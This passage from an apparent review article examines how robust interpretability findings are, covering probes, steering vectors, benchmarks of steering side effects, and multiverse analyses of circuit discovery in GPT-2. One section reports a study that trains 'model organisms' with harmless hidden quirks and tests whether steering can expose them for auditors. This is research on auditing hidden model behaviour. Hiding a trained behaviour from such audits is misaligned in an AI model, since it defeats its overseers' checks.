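Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, used probes to evaluate sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features. They trained a probe for each of 27 concepts, such as singular and plural nouns, and measured how closely the best-matching feature followed the probe's output. Unreliable probes would make this evaluation unreliable too.

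They therefore made the penalty on large weights up to 1,000 times stronger, and the correlation between features and probes stayed stable. It fell only slightly when they flipped 5–15% of the training labels or weighted the two classes unequally. Varying the penalty was an easy test, because a stronger penalty mainly shrinks a probe's weights, and a correlation doesn't change when every output shrinks by the same factor. Results that depend on the direction of the weights can be more sensitive to the penalty. For example, Ying and colleagues' finding about chat training in two Qwen models appeared with one penalty but not with another.

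### Which choices moved results most

The studies used different metrics and ranges of options, so any ranking is rough. The ranking below gives the most weight to choices that reversed a conclusion or greatly changed AUROC.

| Rank | Choice | Largest effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contrast prompts, wording and outcome labels | AUROC of 0.374 or 0.697 in Natarajan and colleagues; a comparison that changed direction in Aamir and Bin Adil |
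| 2 | Test data | AUROC down by 0.21 on another medical exam; about 0.28 on other kinds of truth in Ying and colleagues |
| 3 | Method of fitting the probe | Median AUROC of 0.814 or 0.944 for two linear probes |
| 4 | Layer | Fall of 0.080 or 0.160 on new writing styles; 3–6% of variation in deception probes |
| 5 | Token position | Language order held in 100% or 86% of comparisons; under 1% of variation in deception probes |
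| 6 | Penalty on large weights | Little or no change in Liu and colleagues |

Layer's rank is the least certain. Yen's probe was almost perfect at one layer and close to chance at another, a bigger gap than any in the table, and layer would rank first if a study found many such cases. Numerical precision is not ranked because Aamir and Bin Adil measured its effect on labels but not on the probes' scores.

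Most of these studies varied only one or two axes at a time, so they could easily miss choices that matter in combination. In the language study's main division of topics, for example, the order of English, Hausa and Yoruba held in all four models with mean differences and the final token. It also held in all four when logistic regression weights replaced mean differences. When averaged activations replaced the final token, it failed in one of the three models with complete results, and with both changes it failed in all three. Some of the differences were tiny, and Said and colleagues had chosen layers that suited mean differences, but testing each change separately would have made the order look much more robust than it was.

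## Whether steering results survive other analyses

Most steering papers report that adding the vector makes the model show the trait more on average. That average can hide questions on which the vector had the opposite effect, and it usually comes from one or two models, one set of contrast prompts and one way of setting the coefficient. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad test of how reliable such averages are.

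### Forty behaviours, question by question

Tan and colleagues tested steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat with 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as seeking power or holding a political view. A language model wrote most of the datasets, and each question has two answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. For each behaviour, they built a mean-difference vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the remaining half.

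Their outcome measure was the gap between the logits of the two answers. They steered at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the gaps. The slope, which they call steerability, is positive when the vector works as intended. Slopes varied widely between questions on every dataset, and on several datasets nearly half were negative, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour.

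A vector that added only noise would also move about half of the questions the wrong way, so a figure near 50% may mean that the vector failed. On some datasets, though, the questions fell into two clusters, and the answer format often explained much of the spread. The models were easier to steer when the behaviour's answer had a particular letter, or when it was "Yes" instead of "No". Suppose a vector raises the behaviour's answer by 0.5 relative to the other answer, and also raises answer B by 1.5 relative to answer A. The behaviour's answer then gains 2 on the other answer when it is B and loses 1 when it is A. If it is B in half of the questions, the average change is still +0.5, although the other half move the wrong way.

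Tan and colleagues had already balanced the letters and the yes/no answers in the training questions, so balancing doesn't remove the bias. On other datasets, the format explained little of the variation, and most of it remained unexplained.

The choice of layer and coefficient doesn't seem to explain the failures. Repeating the layer sweep on the study's worst-steering datasets gave the same best layer for almost all of them, and fitting the slope over other ranges of coefficients did not change the overall pattern. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, by contrast, the best layer varied by concept. The first study's multiple-choice format may explain the difference, since it reduces every behaviour to a choice between two answer tokens.

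Tan and colleagues then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, in either the system message or the user's message. Datasets that steered well under the original prompt mostly steered well under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, though steering was weaker on average. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.77 with the original prompts and 0.59 with the changed ones. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. This conclusion is reasonable for the original prompts but too strong for the changed ones, where a correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about a third of the variation in rank.

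### Seven kinds of contrast prompt

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, varied the prompts used to build the vector, which Tan's group had held fixed. A prompt could include any combination of the final answer, an instruction about the behaviour, and five worked examples. Including none of them would make the positive and negative prompts identical, which leaves seven combinations. The researchers compared all seven in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of the same kind, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions per dataset.

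On average across the datasets, every kind of prompt moved the model towards the behaviour, and none was clearly best. But vectors built from the same questions with different prompts were often very different, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. This fits Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that behaviour alone can't single out one correct steering vector.

Steering moved about a third of the individual test questions the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% by dataset. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis, reports the same range, but apparently from the same experiment, so it isn't a second confirmation. The thesis also breaks the results down by prompt type, and the share ranges from 29% to 43%. It was between 9.5% and 22.5% on the six datasets that steered best and around half on the six worst, where some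 prompt types also lowered the average.

Braun also compared which datasets and which questions responded to each vector. Across datasets, many pairs of prompt types had correlations above 0.8, so a behaviour that steered well with one kind of prompt usually steered well with another. Across individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and the vector built from worked examples alone was negatively correlated with many of the others. Researchers therefore can't assume that questions that respond well to one vector will also respond well to another vector for the same behaviour.

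The sample of training pairs mattered much less if it was large enough. On most datasets, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with a vector from 500 pairs, although the 150 were drawn from the 500, which raises the similarity. Braun and colleagues found that with only 5 to 30 pairs, vectors from the same prompt type varied so much that they could not compare prompt types.

Their results also suggest checking, before steering, whether the activation differences from individual training pairs point in similar directions. They did on the datasets where steering worked best. On the worst datasets, the differences were scattered or nearly perpendicular to the steering vector. Scattered differences partly cancel when averaged, so the resulting vector describes few of the pairs well.

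### Three other methods on more models

Steering vectors are one of several ways to change a model's behaviour from the inside. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had tested these methods on a handful of models.

The first method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It compares the next-token probabilities implied by an early layer with those of the final layer, and favours tokens whose probability has risen most. Its developers had reported results only for the Llama 1 family. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of questions on which the model ranked the true answer first rose from 26% to 32% in Llama 1 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. It didn't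 change in five models and fell by two to five percentage points in three. Da Silva and colleagues had picked DoLa's settings for each model by this same score, so no other settings in the search would have produced a higher one.

A scoring error had also inflated one of the original results. The DoLa paper summed its adjusted scores over the tokens of an answer as if they were log-probabilities, which can favour an answer because of its length. Llama 1 7B therefore appeared to improve from 0.41 to 0.64 on a metric based on the total probability of all the true answers. Normalising the scores first gives 0.52, still a substantial gain.

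The other two methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of selected attention heads' average outputs on prompts with examples, and researchers add it to the activations of a prompt without any. A task vector is the whole activation from a prompt with examples, which they substitute at one layer. Da Silva and colleagues tried both on 11 tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words, and compared each method's accuracy with the same model's accuracy when the prompt included five examples.

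| Method | Reached 50% of five-example accuracy | Reached 75% | Reached 90% | Reached 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Each figure is a best-case share of the combinations of model and task. The full search covered eight numbers of attention heads, eight strengths and every layer, or 2,048 settings in a 32-layer model, and the researchers kept the highest score on a test set of 50 word pairs. Even with the best settings, function vectors recovered less than half of the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of the combinations.

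The search also revealed a problem with the assumption behind function vectors that a few attention heads carry the task. When Mistral 7B named capitals, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Such a vector can be useful for steering, but it is poor evidence that a few heads carry the task. Further training after pretraining, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, made function vectors work better on average and task vectors work worse. A researcher who tested only one method could therefore have concluded that such training helps steering or that it hurts, depending on the method.

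### A robust claim and a fragile one

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* makes two related claims, which held up very differently when the researchers changed the analysis. The first is that the best direction for detecting a concept isn't the best one for steering towards it. The second is that a direction between the two can steer better than the mean difference.

Earlier comparisons had usually set one probe against one mean difference. The researchers instead built a continuous family of directions between them:

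w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance of activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot within a class, which is desirable in a probe. When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and the direction is almost exactly that of the mean difference.

In an invented example with two dimensions, the class means differ by 1 in each dimension, and the variance within a class is 9 in the first and 1 in the second. The mean difference weights the two dimensions equally. At λ = 0, the first dimension gets a ninth of the weight of the second. This ratio rises to 6/14, or 0.43, at λ = 5, the average of the two variances, and to 0.98 at λ = 500. Because activation scales differ greatly between models, the researchers measured λ in multiples of the average variance, which they call τ.

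A direction can seem to steer better just because it disturbs the model more. To prevent this, the researchers measured each direction's side effect on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia:

K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p)

where p₀ and p are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when they are identical. They tried six strengths for each direction and interpolated to find its effect at the same small K. The budget was the side effect of the mean difference at one set strength, calculated separately for each model and concept.

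The experiments tested truthfulness, with TruthfulQA questions, and sentiment, with Yelp reviews, in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. In all six combinations, the best probes had λ near τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the best steering directions had λ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ moved the answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness barely worked as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.596, but it still steered the model's answers.

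The researchers repeated the comparison at ten layers per model, with six directions instead of the original fourteen. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the mean difference than those that worked best for probing. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where the mean difference didn't steer the model. In 55 of the other 59 combinations, the sets of near-best directions for the two tasks didn't overlap.

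Sixty combinations built from three models and two datasets provide much less evidence than 60 separate studies. But the claim also held when other choices changed. It held in all six main combinations when the probe and steering texts matched. It also held when the activations were rotated instead of added to, in the four combinations where this produced a large enough side effect to compare. The best steering direction remained at 3τ or beyond for budgets from a quarter to four times the original.

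The second claim looked almost as strong at first. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% better than the mean difference. The researchers chose the direction using one set of held-out reviews and measured the gain on another, so selection on the test data can't explain it. The gain appeared in all 29 layer-model combinations where the mean difference steered sentiment.

It depended heavily on the texts, however. The directions came from the first 120 words of each review, but the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". When the researchers built the directions from the steering prompts themselves, most of the gain disappeared:

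| Texts used to build the directions | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 words of the review | 31% | 56% | 27% |
| Same prompts as for steering | 3% | 31% | −1% |

If the multiverse had varied only the layer, this claim would have held in every analysis. In LLaMA, the baseline seems to have improved, since the mean difference built from the matched prompts had a larger effect than before and half the side effect. The original gain may therefore have come largely from comparing the intermediate direction with a mean difference that was poorly suited to the steering prompts. The matched texts were also much shorter, and the researchers didn't test the effect of length separately.

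For truthfulness, the result did depend on the layer. No intermediate direction achieved the required 10% gain at the main layer, though Qwen came close with 9.6%. In the sweep, nine combinations of layer and model passed. Rotation produced gains of 73% in LLaMA and 40% in Qwen, but for the intermediate directions, the rotation rule acted more strongly on the test questions than on the neutral sentences. The test questions were therefore steered more strongly than the budget suggests, which is a weakness of measuring side effects only on unrelated text.

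### Which answers respond

A separate experiment in the same paper partly explains why steering changes some answers but not others. The researchers asked each model 4,000 factual questions and recorded its most likely answer and five sampled answers. They kept only the questions on which all six answers were wrong, and called the most likely answer "uncertain" if at most two samples repeated it and "confident" if at least four did. They then steered towards a direction for "unknown", which should make the model say that it doesn't know.

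| Change in abstention, in percentage points | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |

In all three models, steering along the "unknown" direction changed uncertain errors more than confident ones. A random direction with the same side effect did too, but the difference was much smaller. Answers that the model barely preferred seem to change under almost any steering, and the "unknown" direction moves them towards abstention more efficiently. This helps to predict which answers will change, but steering leaves in place the confident errors that a user would most like to prevent.

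Steering also made the models abstain on some questions that they had answered correctly. To limit this, the researchers tried steering only the questions that a probe flagged. They had decided in advance that this selective steering should keep at least 80% of the gain on uncertain errors while losing at most half as many correct answers. The probe met this standard only in Qwen, while flagging questions by the model's uncertainty about its first answer token met it only in LLaMA. Someone who had tested one rule in one model could therefore have reported either success or failure, depending on which they chose.

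### Carrying a vector into another model

Two models have different activation spaces, so a vector from one can't be used directly in the other. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* translated vectors with a linear map between the spaces, fitted on neutral text with no information about the concepts. Translated probes kept 81–91% of the target model's own above-chance AUROC, while translated mean differences kept 44–93% of its own steering effect. The probe did better in 11 of 12 comparisons across six ordered pairs of models and two concepts.

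Part of that advantage comes from the metric. AUROC can't exceed 1, so a probe that starts near the maximum can lose a third of its class separation and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. When the researchers measured separation directly, probes kept 65–79% of it and did better than steering in nine comparisons instead of 11. The linear map also described the truthfulness and sentiment texts much less well than neutral text, so it may account for some of the lost steering effect. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers set in advance. The evidence supports partial transfer of steering, but not a firm claim that probes always transfer better.

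### How strength and scoring change the ranking

Stronger steering tends to both increase the trait and damage the answers, so the best method can depend on the strength at which researchers compare them. Suppose that at a low strength, method A raises a trait by 0.6 with damage of 0.02, while method B raises it by 0.5 with damage of 0.05. At a high strength, A raises it by 1.0 with damage of 0.20, and B raises it by 1.3 with damage of 0.12. A is then better on both measures at the low strength and worse on both at the high strength. Such choices can have a large effect. In Heyman and Vandeputte's study, the same vector scored more than twice as high at one coherence limit as at another.

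*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces SteerScope, a benchmark that tests each adjustable method over a range of strengths. The paper contrasts it with FaithSteer-Bench, which tests reliability under changing conditions but fixes each method at a single calibrated strength. Testing at one strength is closer to how someone would deploy a method, but it can't reveal a reversal like the one above.

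SteerScope has 15 metrics covering the target concept, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning baselines, in two sizes of Gemma 2. No activation steering method in either model expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting baseline without greater combined side effects. In the larger model, for example, a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that steers every layer raised the concept score by 1.30 on a 0-to-2 scale, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the side-effect measures.

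Steering methods beat this kind of prompt on some earlier benchmarks, which counted fewer side effects. Both results can be correct, because the ranking depends on which side effects are included and how they are weighted. Someone who needs a stronger effect than prompting can produce might reasonably accept the side effects.

SteerScope combines scores by neither a simple average nor a product. Its overall score, which it takes from an earlier benchmark, is the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, for the concept, relevance to the question, and fluency:

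O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any rating is zero. An answer that expresses the concept fully (2) and fluently (2) but ignores the question (0) scores 0, whereas its ordinary average would be 1.33. A researcher using the average would be more likely to choose a coefficient that produces such answers.

Some of the rankings may also depend on the layer. Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20, which is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller Gemma and halfway through the larger one. They chose that layer to match three trained methods. They found that trained methods tended to have better trade-offs than simple ones such as the mean difference. That may well be true in general, but the simple methods might have done better at layers chosen for them.

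The benchmark also tested prompts in languages other than English, the language used for training. The effect on the target concept often survived, but side effects tended to get worse, and answers became less fluent and less relevant. If only the effect on the concept had been measured, these methods would have seemed robust to the change of language.

### When the test model is itself a choice

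Researchers often test their tools on "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have an unusual behaviour. Steering can help audit these models by bringing the hidden behaviour out in ordinary conversation, where an auditor can spot it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined how much the results depend on the way the model acquired the behaviour.

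The researchers trained 61 models, based on two small language models, to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, tuned so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often when prompted. For the steering test, they took the average difference in activations between the trained model and the model it came from, then added it to the trained model's activations while that model answered unrelated questions. One language model compared the steered and unsteered answers and guessed the quirk, and another rated the guess from 1 to 5.

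The ratings varied widely between training methods, even though the models behaved similarly. The order of the methods often changed with the quirk or the underlying model. The quirk was fairly consistently hard to find when the researchers had mixed it into the model's original preference training instead of adding it afterwards. This method gave roughly the lowest or second-lowest steering score for each quirk and underlying model. Steering and the other tools may therefore look better on typical test models than they would on a model that picked up a behaviour during ordinary training.

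Szablewski and colleagues also tested two kinds of variation in the training data separately. For the cake quirk, changing the order of the examples made little difference over three runs. For the submarine quirk, generating the examples in a different way generally lowered the steering scores, although the new models showed the quirk equally often. The ordering test suggests that differences between training methods aren't just noise, but it involved only one quirk, which was hard to find in any case. Repeating a steering experiment with new random seeds on the same test model would miss most of this variation.

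### Which kinds of steering claim have held

| Kind of claim | How well it has held |
|---|---|
| A vector raises a behaviour on average | Well across contrast prompts, for behaviours that respond at all |
| Some behaviours steer more easily than others | Fairly well across prompts and models |
| One steering method is better than another | Poorly when the strength, texts, side effects or test model change |
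| A vector controls individual answers | Poorly, with about a third moving the wrong way in the widest test of prompts |
| A method works on new models | Poorly for DoLa, function vectors and task vectors |
| A vector still works after translation into another model | Partly, with 44–93% of the effect retained |

The first conclusion is based mainly on multiple-choice questions, where the researchers measured a shift in logits. A shift in the right direction may be too small to change the answer. The evidence on longer answers comes mostly from SteerScope, which confirms that steering can make models express a concept but also finds that it makes their answers less relevant and less fluent.

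Rankings of methods are less stable than rankings of behaviours. The preference for directions near the mean difference is a partial exception. It held when the layer, the texts and the side-effect budget changed, but it covers a broad region of directions, and claims about which direction in that region is best did not hold.

Claims about new models need the most caution. Each of the three methods in "Steering off Course" worked in some models and failed in others. Removing the capitulation direction reduced capitulation in Qwen 7B but had no detectable effect in Llama 8B. The correlations between models in Tan's study are more encouraging, but they show only that the behaviours that are easy to steer in one model tend to be easy to steer in another. A behaviour could rank high in both models and still respond much more weakly in one.

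## A full multiverse of circuit discovery

Most of the probing and steering studies varied only one or two choices at a time. A much fuller test exists for circuit discovery, a third kind of study. A circuit is a small part of a model that can carry out one behaviour by itself. Researchers treat the model as a network of components (mainly attention heads and MLP blocks, the two kinds of unit in each layer) joined by connections called edges, and look for the edges that the behaviour depends on. They do this by ablating activations, which means replacing them with other values. Circuit discovery produces a list of parts, whereas probing produces a score and steering produces a change in behaviour. A circuit is "faithful" if the model still does the task after researchers ablate everything outside it.

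The most studied task is indirect object identification. Given "After Anna and Ben had lunch, Ben gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna".

### Would two analysts file the same statement?

In August 2026, a researcher published a preregistered multiverse analysis of circuit discovery for this task in GPT-2 small. The EU AI Act motivated the study because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach their decisions, and circuits are an obvious source of evidence. The researcher asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool with different defensible settings would file the same statement.

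The grid had seven axes, including the discovery objective, the evaluation metric and the random seed, and every level came from a published implementation. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a structured statement based on its size and the layers it occupied. Using a program instead of a person or a language model kept anyone from interpreting similar circuits differently after seeing the results.

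Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a statement. The flip rate was 73.2%, so nearly three in four pairs of specifications led to different statements. The modal share was 41.1%, and the two most common statements contradicted each other. The metric mattered more than any other axis, but the flip rate would still have been 59.4% if every analyst had used the same one.

The researcher proposes a "filability" rule for such evidence. A claim passes at tolerance α if its modal share is at least 1 − α. At a tolerance of 10%, for example, 90% of specifications would have to agree. The circuit statement would pass only at a tolerance of 58.9% or more. Anyone filing a claim would also have to:

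- list the defensible options, with a citation for each;
- publish the program that turns results into claims;
- report the modal share, the flip rate and the share of specifications discarded at each level;
- break down any pooled figure by group.

This way, the regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is correct. But the modal share depends on which options are listed, so a company could pass by listing a narrow set. It could also pass by making a vague statement, such as "attention heads contribute to the answer", which almost every specification would support.

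### How circuit size distorted the results

The researcher used a threshold rule, fixed in advance, to set the circuit size for each specification, from 10 edges to 10,000, instead of including size as an axis. Size therefore depended on the other choices, and it was also part of the statement. In about four-fifths of all pairs, the circuits differed in size, and that alone would have made many of the statements differ.

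When the researcher removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. This was still above the preregistered threshold, but it was a much bigger drop than standardising any axis had produced. The breakdown by size also includes random circuits, as a baseline:

| Edges | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
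|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 489 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

No single number summarizes this table well, not even the 27.1%. Among pairs of circuits of the same size, 89% have either 10 edges or 10,000, so the figure mostly averages frequent disagreement at one of those sizes with complete agreement at the other. Giving each of the ten sizes equal weight would raise it to about 39%.

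Holding size fixed also changed the comparison with random circuits. In the pooled results, discovered circuits looked less stable than random ones, which would suggest that discovery was worse than picking edges at random. With size held fixed, discovered circuits were more stable at all five sizes up to 200 edges, and less stable only between 500 and 2,000 edges. Random circuits that large probably agree because a big random sample of edges is spread across the model in much the same way every time.

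A third pooled result had the same problem. In 39.7% of comparisons between two circuits, one got the example right and the other got it wrong, while the flip rate for statements was 73.2%. The statements therefore seemed to exaggerate the differences between circuits, and the gap of 33 percentage points exceeded the preregistered threshold of 10. When circuit size was held fixed, however, the gap fell short of the threshold in six of ten cases and was negative in five of those six. The researcher reported the pooled result, as preregistered, alongside the breakdown by size.

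Size probably also explains much of the low overlap between circuits. The median Jaccard overlap was 4%, calculated as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an overlap of only 0.1%. Given the sizes in the table, about 47% of all pairs could not have had an overlap above 4%, even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one.

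A better design would have made circuit size an axis of the multiverse, with every specification producing a circuit at each of the ten sizes. Preregistration did not prevent this mistake, but it did stop the researcher from quietly replacing the pooled figures once the breakdown by size looked different.

### The specifications that produced nothing

The other weakness was that 52.3% of the specifications produced no statement and were discarded, with losses spread unevenly across the metrics. Uneven losses can change a flip rate substantially. Suppose 100 specifications use metric A and all support one conclusion, while 100 use metric B and all support another. The flip rate is 0.50. If only 90 of the first group and 10 of the second are kept, it falls to 0.18, although no individual result has changed. Losses could also raise the flip rate by removing specifications that agree.

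The researcher fixed the rule for discarding specifications in advance and did not repair any that failed it. That was the right decision, but it means the 73.2% describes only the specifications that passed. One of the software's seven discovery objectives didn't run on the software's own standard task.

Some of the confidence intervals were also unusable. The researcher estimated uncertainty by resampling specifications with replacement, but some groups contained only two to five specifications. In a group of two, half of the draws pick the same specification twice, and a specification always agrees with itself. The researcher therefore reported the estimates for these groups without intervals. Choosing a better method after seeing the intervals would have been another undisclosed choice of the kind under study.

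The study covers one model and one task. The researcher preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M, a small model from another family, with 924 runs and three random seeds instead of five, but had not run it when the paper appeared. The researcher calls the flip rate a lower bound because the software lacks some defensible ablation methods. That doesn't follow, since the missing specifications might mostly support the most common statement, which would lower the flip rate.

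### Why the ablation method changes the question

The software came from Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* had already shown that a circuit's faithfulness depends on how researchers measure it. It identified six choices in an ablation experiment, such as whether to ablate whole components or single edges, which values to replace the originals with, and whether to ablate at every token. Seven earlier papers had each used a different combination of these choices.

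Miller and colleagues' main example was the best-known circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one. They had ablated whole components at specific tokens by replacing their activations with averages. Miller and colleagues got higher scores when they ablated edges instead, and lower scores when they ablated at every token. Some combinations of methods gave scores above 100% or below zero, which would probably have made the discoverers doubt the circuit or include different edges.

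Even the order of the arithmetic affected the score. Suppose the full model scores the correct name 4 points above the incorrect one on one prompt and 1 point above it on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Adding the points before dividing gives 5/5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit.

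Miller and colleagues argue that some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose workings are known because it was built from hand-written code. The transformer computes the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the position of each token. Replacing activations with zeros destroys that information, so the circuit must include the edge. The circuit doesn't need the edge when activations are replaced with those from another prompt, because positions are the same in every prompt. In an earlier test, three discovery algorithms had scored lower for missing such edges. When Miller and colleagues matched the expected circuit to the ablation method, all three recovered it perfectly.

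This complicates the 73.2% figure, because a multiverse that mixes ablation methods contains more than one estimand. Some of its flips may therefore not be real disagreements. The mixture still matters to a regulator if companies can choose the estimand without disclosing it.

### Different data, different circuits

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced some of the instability to the inputs. They measured the importance of each edge in GPT-2 small separately for each prompt. Even with exact calculations, an edge's score typically had a standard deviation about half its mean. With the faster gradient-based approximation that researchers usually use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. When researchers average such noisy scores and keep the top edges, a small change in the data can easily produce a different circuit.

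They then reran circuit discovery on 100 resampled datasets for each of eight combinations of model and task. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56, ranging from 0.33 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a year-comparison task to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement. They tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only the GPT-2 agreement circuit reached it.

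Rewording the prompts seemed to change the circuits much less than resampling did, with an average overlap of 0.80. This average excludes subject–verb agreement, where the prompts were too simple to reword. On the five combinations that had both tests, the average overlap was 0.43 for resampling and 0.80 for rewording, so the gap is wider than in the overall averages. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is more stable than the individual edges. However, the resampled circuits were much worse at the task. For indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, they disagreed with the full model on 66% of examples, compared with 16% for the circuits from reworded prompts. Some of the instability may therefore come from comparing poor circuits.

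Their test of seven combinations of settings avoids this problem in one case. On the year-comparison task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, six of the seven circuits had error rates of 19% or 20%. Yet a 10-edge circuit and a 28-edge circuit from this group shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. On the other two tasks, every circuit disagreed with the model at least 69% of the time, so low overlap there is weak evidence about how the model works.

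The 330 circuits for the year-comparison task in GPT-2 small were far from arbitrary. Together they used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, and the most common edge appeared in 91.5% of the circuits.

Overlap figures also need a baseline, because large circuits overlap by chance. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in six models, circuits found with different data samples overlap by 0.80 to 0.92. These circuits keep 70% of the components, and two random sets that large would overlap by about 0.54. The reported overlaps are above chance, but an overlap of 0.80 would be much stronger evidence of stability for circuits with 20 edges.

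### Many circuits, one mechanism?

Two different circuits could still describe the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task. They gave five Pythia models sequences of random words in which an earlier passage began to repeat, and the models had to supply the next word. The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. With three data samples per condition, they found 75 circuits, one for each combination of model, condition and sample.

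The circuits looked different from one another. In Pythia-160M, the average overlap was 0.59 between circuits from the same frequency band and 0.56 between circuits from different bands. But edges that appeared in only one condition improved performance in the other conditions 81–97% as much as in their own, depending on the model. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that discovery algorithms return one of many interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests detected the difference.

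This is good evidence for one copying task, and a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. The evidence also fits a study of larger changes, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), which followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the algorithm stayed stable even when the components implementing it changed.

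According to the 15,840-specification study, however, its circuits were not interchangeable. Any two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015, so chance alone would have produced agreement of nearly 60%.

The reply is weaker than it looks because the smallest circuits were barely doing the task. Accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%, and choosing between two names at random gives 50%. Circuits performing near chance can't be expected to give the same answers, and a third of the specifications had only 10 edges. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a paper on multiverse analysis in computational social science, warns against pushing the method to extremes and cites Auspurg's complaint about a multiverse full of inferior analyses, which seems fair here. By contrast, the circuits that Bayat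 Makou and colleagues found in models of at least 160 million parameters all kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

The largest circuits are harder to dismiss. They were usually right, but kappa was below 0.05 at every size, so their rare mistakes mostly fell on different examples. Interchangeable circuits should share more of their mistakes. But these circuits also led to identical statements, so their differences would not have affected a filing. The two studies used different tasks and models, and neither establishes whether the circuits for indirect object identification share one mechanism.

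Faithfulness scores can't settle it either. When Seth and colleagues ran six discovery algorithms on that task in GPT-2 small, one found a circuit that scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two tests of faithfulness. Its 15 most important components included none of the 15 attention heads that earlier researchers had identified. Another algorithm found nine of those heads, and its circuit scored 1.00 and 0.88 on the same tests.

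### What applies to probes and steering vectors

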